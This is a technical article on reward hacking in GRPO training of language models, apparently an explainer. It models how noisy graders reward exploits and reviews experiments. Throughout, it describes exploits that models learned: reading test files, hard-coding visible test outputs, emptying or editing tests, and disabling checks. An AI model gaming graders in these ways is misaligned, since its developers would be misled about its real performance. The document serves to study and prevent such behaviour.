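A developer can check for these patterns before a long training run and repeat the check at saved points during it.

1. Collect rollouts from the model on the tasks that training will use, including tasks it rarely solves.
2. Establish which attempts are correct without relying on the grader, for example through human review or a stricter test suite.
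3. Sort the wrong attempts by what they do, such as ordinary bugs, race conditions, stored answers, empty answers and changes to the tests.
4. Grade every attempt several times under training conditions, and compute a pass rate for each kind and for correct attempts.
5. Compare each kind's pass rate with the average for all attempts at the same task, and then with the rate for correct attempts.
6. Record how often each kind occurs and on how many tasks it passes.

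A kind of incorrect attempt that passes less often than the average attempt should become rarer. If its pass rate is between the average and the rate for correct attempts, it may become more common early in training and then decline, which delays learning. If it passes at least as often as correct attempts, the developer should repair the grader before training, because more steps may strengthen the exploit. These comparisons predict average behaviour and can fail for a rare exploit, because chance affects whether it spreads early in training.

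*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which covers testing graders before training, uses an exploit rate as well as the false positive rate. The exploit rate is the share of sampled answers that are both wrong and rewarded. In the word-counting example, the stored total has a false positive rate of 100% but accounts for only 1% of attempts. The 100% shows how strongly training will reward the exploit, and the 1% shows how often the model currently uses it.

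Random sampling can miss a rare kind of output. If the model uses an exploit in 1% of rollouts, a sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing no example. The developer should therefore add hand-written exploits to the sample and report their pass rates separately, because the developer chose how often they appear. As with flaky tests, a few correct results are weak evidence of reliability. Even if an exploit fails all 30 gradings, its pass rate could be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, which may be above the average pass rate on a task that the model solves 5% of the time.

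## How one lucky reward can start an exploit

Whether a rare exploit gets its first reward depends on chance. That reward can have a large effect, because GRPO gives a very large advantage to a rollout that is the only one in its group to pass.

### The advantage of a lone success

If $k$ of the $n$ rollouts in a group pass, the mean reward is $k/n$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(n-k)}/n$. From these, Pu and colleagues derive the advantages of a pass and a failure:

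$$A_{\text{pass}}=\sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}}=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{n-k}}$$

With $k = 1$, the lone success gets $\sqrt{n-1}$ and each failure gets $-1/\sqrt{n-1}$.

| | Group of 8 | Group of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Lone success | +2.65 | +5.57 |
| Each failure | −0.38 | −0.18 |
| Lone success, without dividing by the standard deviation | +0.88 | +0.97 |

The lone success therefore has 7 times the weight of each failure in a group of eight, and 31 times in a group of 32. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that not dividing by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, shrinks the success's advantage nearly threefold in groups of eight and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128.

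How much a larger advantage changes the update depends on the number of rollouts in the step, because the trainer averages over all of them. In a step of 512 rollouts, a lone success counts about twice as much in a group of 32 as in a group of eight. If the trainer instead keeps the number of tasks fixed, groups of 32 require four times as many rollouts as groups of eight, so each lone success counts about half as much, but there are more chances to get one.

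A group of eight failures adds nothing to the reward-based update, because its advantages are all zero. Gupta and Joshi note that groups with equal rewards are common even when the grader makes no mistakes. If one of the eight gets a false positive, the whole reward-based update for that task comes from the error.

Some trainers discard groups whose rewards are all equal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares the methods by how they treat the standard deviation, and in that comparison this filter distinguishes DAPO from GRPO. The filter keeps the misgraded group because the false positive makes its rewards unequal.

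A failed exploit also goes unpenalized on a task where every other rollout fails, because the group then produces no update. If the exploit passes, it gets +2.65. On a task where two of the eight rollouts succeed without an exploit, a failed exploit gets −0.58. A model can therefore keep trying an unreliable exploit on hard tasks without the reward discouraging it.

### Waiting for the first reward

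The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that in 1 of 1,000 rollouts of the word-counting task, the model skips the counting and returns the total from a results file that an earlier job left on the disk. The file is there on 5% of gradings, and the trainer collects 512 rollouts per step.

One rollout in 20,000 is then rewarded for using the exploit. At 512 rollouts per step, the first one comes after 20,000 / 512 ≈ 39 steps on average. The chance of seeing none in 100 steps is (1 − 1/20,000)⁵¹²⁰⁰, or about 8%. If the file were always there, one rollout in 1,000 would be rewarded for using the exploit, and the average wait would be about two steps.

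| Exploit's pass rate | Average wait | 10% of runs have a reward by about | 10% of runs still have none at about | Runs with no reward in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 steps | step 1 | step 5 | almost none |
| 20% | 10 steps | step 1 | step 22 | 0.004% |
| 5% | 39 steps | step 4 | step 90 | 8% |
| 1% | 195 steps | step 21 | step 450 | 60% |

Intermittent reward therefore delays the exploit's first reward and makes its timing vary more between runs. When the chance of a first reward is the same at every step, the average gap between two independent runs is about as long as the average wait. If the exploit passes 5% of the time, two runs that differ only in their seeds would first reward it about 39 steps apart on average, compared with about two steps if it always passes.

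After the first reward, the exploit still has to become common before reward hacking sets in. How much the early luck matters depends on how far one reward moves the model. Suppose each reward doubles the exploit's frequency, and the frequency stays constant between rewards. The wait for the second reward then averages 20 steps, the wait for the third averages 10, and so on. The total wait averages 78 steps, half of which is the wait for the first reward, with a standard deviation of about 45 steps.

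If each reward raises the frequency by only 10%, the waits add up to about 430 steps. The standard deviation is about 94 steps, which is more steps than before but only 22% of the total instead of 58%. The exploit now needs dozens of rewards to become common, so any single lucky reward matters less. One lucky reward is most likely to decide the outcome when updates are large, few groups contribute to each step, or the run is short.

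These estimates assume that nothing else changes how often the model uses the exploit. But updates on other tasks may make the exploit more or less common before its first reward, and a penalty for moving away from the reference model pulls its frequency back towards the starting value. As with correct answers, the trainer can't reinforce an exploit that the model never tries.

If the trainer collects 32 rollouts per task instead of eight, with the same number of tasks, the average wait in the example falls from 39 steps to 10. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on LeetCode programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and graders with deliberate loopholes. They also found that more rollouts per problem could lead to earlier onset, which they defined as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts used the loophole.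 They attribute this to a better chance of discovering a rare exploit.

Larger groups are also more likely to include a rare honest solution. If the model solves a task 5% of the time, Pu and colleagues' formula gives a 34% chance that a group of eight rollouts contains both a success and a failure, and an 81% chance for a group of 32. In their AppWorld experiments, training with 32 rollouts per task ended 16.4 percentage points ahead of training with eight, though it also used four times as many rollouts in total. A larger group may therefore help honest solutions more than the exploit when the model can occasionally solve the task, but if the model never solves it, the larger group only gives the exploit more chances.

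### When the exploit keeps growing

After its first reward, the exploit becomes more common in expectation only if it passes more often than the average rollout on the same task. If $f$ is the exploit's pass rate, $q$ the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards, the exploit's expected advantage in a large group is

$$\frac{f-q}{\sigma}$$

Rad and colleagues compare this to natural selection. Like the missing lock, an exploit that passes 5% of the time can spread on tasks the model almost never solves, but it should become less common where honest solutions pass more often than it does.

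The large-group formula gives the right direction but can badly overstate the size of the effect on hard tasks. In the example, if only the exploit passes, the formula gives an expected advantage of about +7. In a group of eight, the exploit gets +2.65 on 5% of its uses and zero on the rest, which averages +0.13. The next table gives exact averages for groups of eight, assuming that the other seven rollouts do not use the exploit and pass independently.

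| Pass rate of the other rollouts | Exploit passes 5% | Exploit passes 20% | Exploit always passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.13 | +0.53 | +2.65 |
| 1% | +0.10 | +0.50 | +2.58 |
| 5% | 0.00 | +0.37 | +2.35 |
| 10% | −0.12 | +0.23 | +2.09 |
| 30% | −0.49 | −0.20 | +1.37 |

The direction reverses exactly where the exploit passes as often as the other rollouts, whatever the group size.

The rule only approximates how training changes the exploit's frequency. Rad and colleagues derive it exactly for a version of the update with a penalty that keeps each new model close to the previous one. In their equations for plain GRPO, the push on an approach also depends on how often the model uses it. A rare exploit can therefore become rarer even if it passes more often than average, because a common correct approach gains probability faster.

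Treating each task separately is another approximation, because a failed exploit on one task can make the model less likely to try it on others. In the waiting-time example, the model uses the exploit about 20 times for each reward. Suppose ten of those uses are on tasks it never solves and ten are on tasks it solves 30% of the time. The expected advantages add up to about +1.3 on the first ten and −4.9 on the others, so overall the model should learn to use the exploit less. The two would balance if about 79% of the uses were on tasks the model never solves. If the exploit passed 20% of the time, 27% would be enough.

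The model may also learn to use the exploit only where honest attempts fail. Penalties on easier tasks would then no longer discourage the exploit, and its growth would depend on how long the hard tasks stay hard. In Pu and colleagues' main run, groups in which every rollout failed disappeared within about ten steps, so a 5% exploit would have had little time to spread. The exploit would have much longer on a task whose tests wrongly reject every correct solution, because honest attempts at that task can never pass.

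The order of the tasks can have a similar effect. Deng and colleagues found that reward hacking began earlier when training started with easy problems than under many other orderings. They suggest this is because the hard problems then come late in training, when the model has already discovered the loophole and few correct solutions compete with it. This possible explanation agrees with the growth rule, but they did not test it separately.

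### From an unreliable exploit to a reliable one

Even if an exploit should eventually recede under the growth rule, early luck can make it common for a while. By step 40 in the waiting-time example, about 36% of runs would have had no rewarded use of the exploit, and about 8% would have had at least three. In those luckier runs, the model may use the exploit often enough to discover a more reliable version.

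To look for a leftover results file, the model has to list folders and open files. Suppose that in 1 of 50 rollouts where it does this, it opens the test file instead and returns the total that the test expects, which passes every time. If the model searches for leftover files in 1 of 1,000 rollouts, this reliable exploit appears in 1 of 50,000, or about once in 98 steps. If a streak of lucky rewards raises the search rate to 2%, the exploit appears about once in five steps.

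The exploit's first appearance earns an advantage of +2.65 if every other rollout in the group fails. Unlike the search for leftover files, it still has an expected advantage of +1.37 on tasks that the model solves 30% of the time, so rising honest success no longer eliminates it. A random grading error started the process, but the surviving exploit depends on a systematic one. Rerunning the tests late in training would therefore give the same pass every time and would not reveal how the habit began.

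In a related experiment by Deng and colleagues, the prompt showed the model some example tests, and code that passed only those examples earned the full reward. Among rollouts that passed this way, ordinary incorrect programs were much more common than clear hard-coding of the expected outputs, yet hard-coding came to dominate training. A plausible reason is that an incorrect program passes only when the examples happen to miss its fault, whereas hard-coded answers pass on any task with visible examples. The grader behaved consistently, so the experiment supports the idea that training can move from accidental passes to a dependable exploit, but it does not show that a lucky streak plays a role.

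Deng and colleagues also estimated how much reinforcing the loophole on one problem encouraged its use on others. Rollouts on the three problems with the strongest estimated influence included shortcuts such as a list of stored answers for particular inputs. These estimates come from a simulator fitted to the training records, so they are weaker evidence than retraining without those problems would be. If the estimates are right, a lucky reward matters more on some tasks than on others.

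When a rollout contains many similar subtasks, one early success with an exploit could also lead to several more in the same rollout, before any update. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes an evaluation in which models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier games. They had a way to find the hidden solution, but often needed several games to discover it. After a model had used it once, it was much more likely to use it again than the overall rate would suggest. Some of this difference may be because some attempts were more prone to cheating from the start.

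### Experiments with planted keywords

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured how quickly a rare rewarded behaviour spreads. The company trained Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model, for 100 steps with a batch size of 128. It asked the model for short texts and secretly rewarded one word that had nothing to do with the instructions.

To vary the starting frequency, Prime Intellect asked for a story about an ancient forest and planted a different word in each run.

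| Planted word | Share of responses before training | Steps until half of responses used it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still rising. Prime Intellect concludes that rarer exploits take longer to spread, but that no frequency is low enough to be safe. The data support this down to about one response in 640. They do not cover an exploit that the model tries once in a million rollouts, which would probably not appear in a run of this length. The lowest frequencies may also be very rough, because all six match whole numbers of appearances in 640 responses, which would mean that "Tuesday" appeared only once.

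The planted word, "Tuesday", was rewarded every time it appeared, so the first reward should have come early. If the batch size is the number of rollouts per step, the word would have appeared about once every five steps at the start. It must therefore have spent most of the hundred steps becoming more common. If it had been rewarded only 5% of the time, the first reward alone would have taken 100 steps on average, and 37% of runs would have ended without one.

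In another set of experiments, the planted word was "silver" and the model also had to follow visible instructions, such as writing exactly five sentences without commas. The reward was a weighted average of the score for these instructions and the hidden score for "silver". Prime Intellect changed how strictly it scored the visible instructions.

| Scoring of the visible instructions | Visible score during training | Steps until half of responses used "silver" |
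|---|---|---|
| Every check must pass | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The word spread fastest when the visible task was too hard for the model, and next fastest when the model already had a perfect score. In both cases, the visible scores hardly differ within a group, so the hidden word causes most of the difference in reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would strengthen the effect. Suppose the hidden score has a weight of 10% and one of eight responses contains "silver". If the visible scores are equal, that response gets an advantage of +2.65. If they vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, its average advantage is about +0.9.

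Making the visible task harder can help an exploit spread, even if the exploit conflicts with the task. Prime Intellect added an instruction that no word could contain the letter "v", which rules out "silver". The instruction was hard for the model to follow, its visible score stopped rising, and "silver" spread more readily than before. A developer who adds a stricter test to block an exploit should check that the model can still earn reward by doing the task honestly.

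The starting frequency of an exploit predicts its onset less reliably when other conditions change. Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher initial rate of hacking could take much longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate. Prime Intellect varied the word but kept the model and request the same, whereas different starting models can also differ in how often they solve the tasks honestly. Deng and colleagues also report that onset varied between repeated runs of the same recipe. Prime Intellect gives one result per setting, so gaps as small as the one between 47 and 51 steps could easily be chance.

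Without a system prompt, "silver" took off at step 64 in the one-billion-parameter model and at step 66 in the three-billion-parameter model. When a system prompt told the models that they could optimise for any scoring pattern, "silver" took off at step 51 in the smaller model but did not take off within 100 steps in the larger one. The prompt's effect may depend on model size, or one of these runs may have been unusual.

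Prime Intellect sells training services, and its post ends by offering free credits for similar experiments on its platform, so it has an interest in showing that small, cheap runs are informative. But the experiments are easy to repeat, since an example run cost $0.64 and took 30 minutes. A developer could test the waiting-time estimate directly by rewarding "silver" on only 5% of its appearances and repeating the run with many seeds.

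## Testing whether reward noise made two runs diverge

A random grading error that rewarded an exploit could explain why one run learned it and another did not, but so could differences in the sampled rollouts, task order or starting model. Runs of the same recipe also diverge when the grader is almost deterministic, so it takes an experiment to show that a grading error was responsible.

### Ten runs with the same settings

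In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on short Python problems. The prompt showed one test, and code that passed it earned a reward of 1, minus a small penalty for length. The model never saw the remaining tests, and they did not affect the reward.

They trained ten seeds for 120 steps each, then tried each model on 60 new problems. A run counted as collapsed if its code passed the visible test on fewer than 5% of the problems. It counted as hacking if the share of problems where its code passed the visible test exceeded the share where it passed every test by more than 30 percentage points.

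In ten further runs, they subtracted a penalty from the reward equal to ten times a small classifier's estimated probability that the model had cheated. To get this estimate, they asked the model whether it had responded truthfully, supplied the answer "Yes", and applied the classifier to the model's internal activations at that point.

| | Hacking | Collapsed | Counted as honest |
|---|---|---|---|
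| No penalty | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| With the penalty | 2 | 1 | 7 |

The "honest" run without the penalty passed the visible test on five problems and solved none of them completely. It was honest only in the sense that it had few passes that could have come from hacking. Each of the seven hacking runs passed the visible test on at least 90% of the 60 problems but passed every test on only one.

The grader ran a fixed test and counted characters, without an LLM judge. An occasional timeout could have failed good code, but code that fits only the visible test will normally pass it every time, so the exploit did not depend on random grading errors. The split between the seven hacking runs and the other three therefore can't be attributed to reward noise.

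A single pair of runs provides little evidence. If 70% of runs hack, then in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of randomly chosen pairs, one run will hack and the other won't.

### Other reasons for runs to differ

The 325 runs of Deng and colleagues show similar variation in onset. They ran each of eight recipes ten times, with different seeds but the same task order. They then split the ten runs at random and used the median onset of five to predict the median of the other five. The average error was 23.5%, and for one recipe it was 44.5%.

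Their graders were also ordinary programs. A solution earned the main reward by passing either the real tests or a weaker check that contained the loophole. Some programs timed out, and the paper describes its environments as stochastic, so there may have been a little grading noise. But their simulator produced a realistic spread of onsets without a separate term for grading errors. It randomly draws which rollouts are correct, which use the loophole and which do neither, then estimates how the update changes the next draw. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. Random sampling of rollouts may therefore be enough to explain most of the spread, although the simulator learned from real runs and could have absorbed some effects of grading errors.

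Task order can make a larger difference. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to pick four promising orders of the same tasks. In training, onset came 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four simpler ones, one of them random. Two random shuffles would probably differ less, but if a seed changes both the task order and the sampling, either could cause a difference between runs.

The model may also have learned the exploit before reinforcement learning began. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models a number puzzle in one file and a program that checks the answer in another. The model could solve the puzzle or edit either file to make the check pass. Two of eight models learned to cheat when trained directly with GRPO.

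Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating, and ran the same GRPO training. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not learned to cheat without the fine-tuning, now cheated on 96% of test problems. Without the cheating examples in the fine-tuning data, its cheating rate stayed near zero throughout GRPO. With fine-tuning sets of 2,000 examples, three smaller models generally began cheating later when 5% of the examples contained cheating than when 10% or 20% did.

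The grader only ran the checking program, so a model that replaced the check with one that always passed would get a false positive every time. Because such errors are systematic, the experiment shows the effect of the starting model, not of reward noise.

The form of an exploit can suggest where the model learned it. When the fine-tuned 7B model cheated, it nearly always disabled the check, while a 3B model that learned to cheat during GRPO alone changed the puzzle's target number. The models also differ in size, so this comparison doesn't prove where each exploit came from. Still, a developer investigating two runs should look for the exploit in the fine-tuning data and confirm that both runs used identical starting weights, tasks, task order and container images.

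No published experiment appears to have shown directly that a random grading error started reward hacking, by removing the error and finding that the exploit no longer spread. Gupta and Joshi's ten runs with an LLM judge come closer, but the rollouts also differed between runs, and the judge accepted empty answers, a fault that the model could exploit repeatedly.

### Why the same seed does not replay a run

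The obvious test, restarting the run with the same seed and a corrected grader, may change more than the rewards, because each draw from a random-number generator depends on the seed and on how many draws came before it. If a sandbox fault causes a retry that uses one random number, every later draw from the same generator shifts by one place.

Runs can diverge even when tokens are not sampled at random. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 attempts at software repair tasks from three models. Scores from single evaluation runs had a standard deviation above 1.5 percentage points even at temperature 0. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these early differences led to different ways of solving the problem. The models were not being trained. In training, these differences would also change the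 update, and therefore the model that generates the next batch of attempts.

An exact replay needs the saved weights, the optimiser's internal state, the state of every random-number generator, the position in the task list, and arithmetic that repeats bit for bit. If the grader is an outside service, the replay also needs its stored verdicts. Feng and colleagues repeated runs exactly, which shows that bit-for-bit replay is possible in a small setup with an exact checker. Without exact replay, a rerun with the same seed is only another sample of the runs that the training setup can produce.

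### Logging and regrading the rollouts

An investigation is much easier if the trainer has kept the right records from the start:

1. the full text of each rollout, with its task, group, training step and model version
2. each raw grade, including individual test results, the judge's complete reply, timeouts and retries
3. the reward and advantage that entered the update
4. the container image, the server, and any files that the grader could read
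5. regular checkpoints that include the optimiser's state.

For short programming tasks, 100,000 rollouts of 1,500 tokens each take up less than a gigabyte as text. Long agent tasks need far more storage because the container's files must be saved too.

With these records, the developer can collect every rollout that used the exploit in either run, including those that received no reward, and grade each one perhaps 20 times under the original conditions. Different results would suggest different explanations for why the runs diverged.

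| Result of regrading | Most likely reason the runs diverged |
|---|---|
| The exploit always passes, but only one run tried it early on | Sampling of rollouts |
| The exploit always passes, and both runs tried it equally often | How well honest attempts competed with it, or later chance |
| The exploit sometimes passes, both runs tried it equally often, and only one earned a reward | Possibly luck in grading |
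| The rewarded rollout never passes again | Possibly a fault or leftover file at the original grading |

Suppose regrading shows that an exploit passes 5% of the time. Two runs each used it 20 times in the first 40 steps, and one earned a single reward while the other earned none. The chance of 20 failures in a row is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so grading luck could easily account for the difference. But if the unrewarded run had used the exploit only twice, the main difference would be how often the model tried it.

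This comparison depends on finding the failed attempts, which is difficult if the developer searches only among rewarded rollouts. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors on multi-turn coding attempts in which the model could edit the tests. They measured how often a detector scored a shortcut above an honest attempt at the same problem, so guessing would score 0.5. Detectors trained only on successful exploits scored between 0.13 and 0.65 at recognising shortcuts, whether or not they succeeded. Detectors trained on all shortcut attempts scored between 0.96 and 0.998.

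Simple filters can also hide evidence of shortcuts. Jiang and colleagues at first skipped very short solutions and most attempts that failed the visible tests, but they later found 104 shortcuts in a random sample of 1,000 skipped attempts. In 99 of these, the model had emptied or gutted the test file without writing a solution.

The developer can then search for the first rewarded use of the exploit in the run that learned it. Finding one is not evidence that it mattered, because every run that hacks has a first rewarded exploit. The early version may also look different from the final one. For example, a search for leftover files may have later turned into reading the test file. It therefore helps to trace several steps back from the established exploit and check each related behaviour.

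### Rerunning with one reward corrected

To test whether a particular reward mattered, the developer can return to the last checkpoint before it and change only that reward.

1. Restore the weights and the optimiser's state.
2. Replay the stored batches up to the update that contained the lucky reward, without generating new rollouts.
3. Make two copies. Apply the original reward in one copy and the corrected reward in the other, recomputing the advantages of the whole group.
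4. Continue each copy many times with fresh sampling, and record whether and when reward hacking begins.

The test has to replay the stored rollouts. If the model uses the exploit once in 1,000 attempts, it probably won't use it on the same task in a fresh batch, so there will be no reward to correct.

If the exploit was the only rollout in its group to pass, correcting its reward makes every advantage in the group zero. Some trainers would then replace the group with one from another task. The corrected copy should leave the group's slot in the batch empty, because a replacement would make the two updates differ by more than the reward.

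One continuation of each copy is not enough, because runs can diverge even without reward noise. Feng and colleagues' ten continuations from one checkpoint ended with very different behaviour, although an exact checker supplied every reward. If 12 of 20 continuations hack with the original reward and 11 of 20 with the corrected one, correcting that reward made little difference. If 16 hack with the original and four with the corrected one, chance would be very unlikely to produce so large a difference (p is about 0.0004).

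Removing the first mistaken reward may only delay hacking. In the earlier waiting-time example, the next mistaken reward would come another 39 steps later on average. A short experiment could therefore suggest that the first reward determined whether the run hacked, when it only made hacking start sooner. To help distinguish the two, the developer can record the step at which hacking starts and run another set of continuations that also corrects every later false positive on the exploit. If hacking disappears only in that set, it was caused by the grading errors as a whole rather than by any single one.

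As a control, the developer can also run a set of continuations after correcting a different error from the same step, such as a false positive on an ordinary bug. This is useful because any change to the weights will alter later rollouts, even if it has nothing to do with the exploit. If the lucky reward led to the hacking, correcting it should prevent hacking more often than correcting the unrelated error.

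This experiment's result applies to only one checkpoint. Another run might depend less on luck, or depend on a different reward, so a general claim would require testing checkpoints from several runs.

### Crossing training seeds with noise seeds

A developer can test the general claim directly by adding artificial noise to a reliable grader. Countdown-Code would suit this test because an exact check identifies correct solutions, and comparing the files with the originals reveals every attempt to tamper with them. The grader could reward a random 20% of tampering attempts and give the rest no reward.

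The random errors need their own generator, separate from the one that orders tasks and samples tokens. Each error should depend only on the noise seed, the training step, the task and the rollout's position in its group. An extra request or retry then doesn't shift later errors. Six training seeds combined with six noise seeds give 36 runs. If $Y_{ij}$ is the onset with training seed $i$ and noise seed $j$, then

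$$Y_{ij}=\mu+T_i+N_j+I_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $T_i$ is the average effect of the training seed, and $N_j$ is the average effect of the noise seed. $I_{ij}$ is the remainder, including the effect of the particular combination of seeds and any variation from hardware. Most of the effect of noise would probably be in $I_{ij}$, because a lucky draw matters only if the model is using the exploit at that moment. Noise could therefore matter even if $N_j$ is small. Running some combinations twice shows how much of $I_{ij}$ comes from hardware.

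If the arithmetic repeats exactly, runs with the same training seed are identical until their rewards first differ, so reward noise must have caused any later difference between them. This doesn't show that the noise acted by rewarding the exploit, because a wrong grade on an unrelated task could also change later rollouts. The experiment also needs comparison runs without reward noise.

| Version of the grader | Treatment of the exploit | Use |
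|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Never gets a reward | Shows whether hacking occurs without these grading errors |
| Noisy | Gets a reward of 1 on 20% of uses | Shows how often runs split when luck is present |
| Averaged | Gets its average advantage on every use | Keeps the incentive but removes the luck |

In the averaged version, giving an exploit its average reward every time can strengthen the incentive to use it. For example, an exploit that earns 1 on a fifth of its uses has an average reward of 0.2. If it gets 0.2 every time and the other seven rollouts in its group fail, GRPO's standardisation turns that 0.2 into an advantage of +2.65. The noisy grader gives the same advantage on only a fifth of uses, so the fixed reward makes the incentive five times too strong.

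The trainer should instead compute the group's advantages once with the exploit passing and once with it failing, and combine them with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. If several rollouts in a group use the exploit, the trainer has to average over every combination of passes and failures. With a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, such as Dr. GRPO, a fixed reward of 0.2 would work because it gives the same average advantage, 0.175.

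The averaged runs also need some harmless disturbance in place of different noise seeds, such as a change in rounding alone, which Feng and colleagues used. If the noisy runs split between hacking and honest behaviour while the averaged runs with the same training seeds all end up behaving alike, random grading errors are a good explanation for the split. If the averaged runs split in the same way, tiny disturbances and sampling are enough to cause it.

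This design takes 36 noisy runs, 36 averaged runs and perhaps six with a perfect grader. Based on the totals Deng and colleagues report, a run took about 13 GPU-hours with their 0.6-billion-parameter model and 49 with their four-billion-parameter model, so 78 runs would need about 1,000 GPU-hours with the smaller model or 3,800 with the larger. Prime Intellect's planted-word runs would be far cheaper, at about $50 for all 78 if each cost as much as its example. A small experiment like this can show that noise is able to make runs diverge, but the checkpoint test is needed to examine whether it did so in a particular large run.

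### How many runs are enough

A training run with 100,000 rollouts is still one observation of whether the recipe leads to reward hacking, because each update affects all the rollouts that follow.

The formula for missed flaky tests also applies to runs. If none of $n$ independent runs hacks, the highest share of hacking runs that remains plausible at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

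| Runs without any hacking | One-sided 95% upper bound on the true share |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Five clean runs are therefore compatible with a recipe that produces hacking in almost half of runs. Similarly, all five seeds in Moya and colleagues' experiment lost correctness, but this shows only that the true share of seeds that would do so is probably above 55%.

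Comparing two recipes takes more runs than many people expect. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least as unlikely as the observed one if both groups had the same underlying rate. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, seven of ten runs showed hacking in one group and two of ten in the other, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. One of ten runs counted as honest in the first group and seven of ten in the second, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. The penalty probably did change the outcome, but one or two runs can greatly change how strong the evidence looks.

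Even if the true rates were 70% and 20%, ten runs per group would give a p-value below 0.05 only 43% of the time. The next table gives the approximate number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at that threshold.

| True hacking rates | Runs needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 90% and 20% | 10 |
| 70% and 20% | 19 |
| 50% and 20% | 45 |
| 30% and 20% | 310 |

These figures assume independent runs, but runs in the crossed experiment that share a training seed are not independent. The analysis should therefore compare runs within each training seed before combining the results across seeds.

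The onset step gives more information than a yes-or-no outcome, but runs that finish without hacking need careful treatment. Deng and colleagues assign them the last step of training as their onset. For one recipe with a low learning rate, the median of five runs then predicted the median of the other five with zero error, probably because most of those runs never reached the threshold rather than because their onsets were remarkably consistent. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study before an event occurs, can instead treat the onset of a run that finishes without hacking as later than its last step.

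Missing results can also bias the comparison. Jiang and colleagues launched some of their runs before adding regular tests on new problems, so only 11 of 16 runs in some groups had those results. They checked the training records of the runs without them and found similar rates of cheating. A developer should decide in advance how to count runs that crash or lack measurements, because a run that collapses into empty answers may be more likely to be stopped early.

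### Errors in the measured hacking rate

Some apparent differences between runs come from measurement error. Jiang and colleagues counted a run as hacking if its gap was more than 30 percentage points. Of the two runs with the penalty that counted as hacking, one had a gap of 33 points, or 20 problems out of 60. The 95% interval for such a measurement is about 23% to 46%. If the gap had been two problems smaller, the run would have counted as honest, and the p-value for hacking would have dropped from 0.07 to 0.02.

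Onset has a similar weakness because it is the first step at which a noisy measurement crosses a limit. Suppose the limit is 50%, the true hacking rate stays at 45% for ten steps, and the trainer samples 256 independent rollouts per step. The measured rate has about a 6% chance of reaching the limit at each step, and a 47% chance of doing so at least once. Rollouts on the same task tend to resemble each other, so the real chance of recording onset too early is probably higher. Requiring the average over several steps to cross the limit reduces this error.

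Sampling temperature also affects how often a model cheats. Khalifa and colleagues' fine-tuned 7B model cheated on 96.3% of problems at temperature 0 and 85.0% at temperature 1. Both training runs should therefore be evaluated with the same settings and on the same problems. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the score from a single evaluation run could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, and they recommend several independent runs per task.

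The definition of cheating is another source of error. Jiang and colleagues compared a simple rule with an LLM judge's verdicts on 319 rollouts. The rule flagged a rollout as cheating if its code gave wrong answers to hidden inputs and its outputs were constant, empty or copied from the visible tests. It flagged 119 rollouts, but the judge confirmed only 82. The other 37 were honest programs that had timed out, crashed or printed a constant because of a bug. Timeouts can therefore make an honest run appear to hack, even if they did not affect its training.

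A low hacking rate may also mean that the model has stopped producing code. When Jiang and colleagues continued ten runs with an early version of the truthfulness penalty, measured cheating was zero at step 360, but 90% of attempts contained no solution. Other runs recovered from a similar state. One of them, trained with a different penalty, produced no code at step 120, but only 17% of its attempts were empty at step 240. Because a run that appears to have collapsed can recover later, the developer should record honest passes, exploits and empty answers as separate shares of all attempts at several points in training.

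## Choosing corrections and checking their side effects

A developer who knows that a grader sometimes rewards wrong answers can grade again, add a second grader, adjust the rewards or change the training update. Each option reduces some errors but leaves others unchanged or makes them worse. Many of these corrections don't stop an exploit that passes every time, because they act on errors that vary from one grading to the next.

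### Rerunning the rollouts that passed

Suppose a test suite gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time, on correct and wrong code alike, and its errors on different runs are independent. If every rollout that passes is tested again and earns the reward only if it passes both times, wrong code earns the reward 0.05² = 0.25% of the time instead of 5%, and correct code earns it 0.95² ≈ 90% of the time instead of 95%. If 10% of rollouts pass the first run, the number of test runs rises by 10%.

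Youden's index stays at 0.90 because the true and false positive rates fall by the same amount. The second run still helps on hard tasks. If the model solves a task 5% of the time, the second run cuts the share of rewards that are undeserved from half to 5%. On a task the model solves 95% of the time, hardly any rewards are undeserved even with one run, so the second run mainly rejects correct work.

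| Rule | Correct code accepted | Ordinary wrong code accepted | Missing lock accepted | Stored total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 95% | 5% | 20% | 100% |
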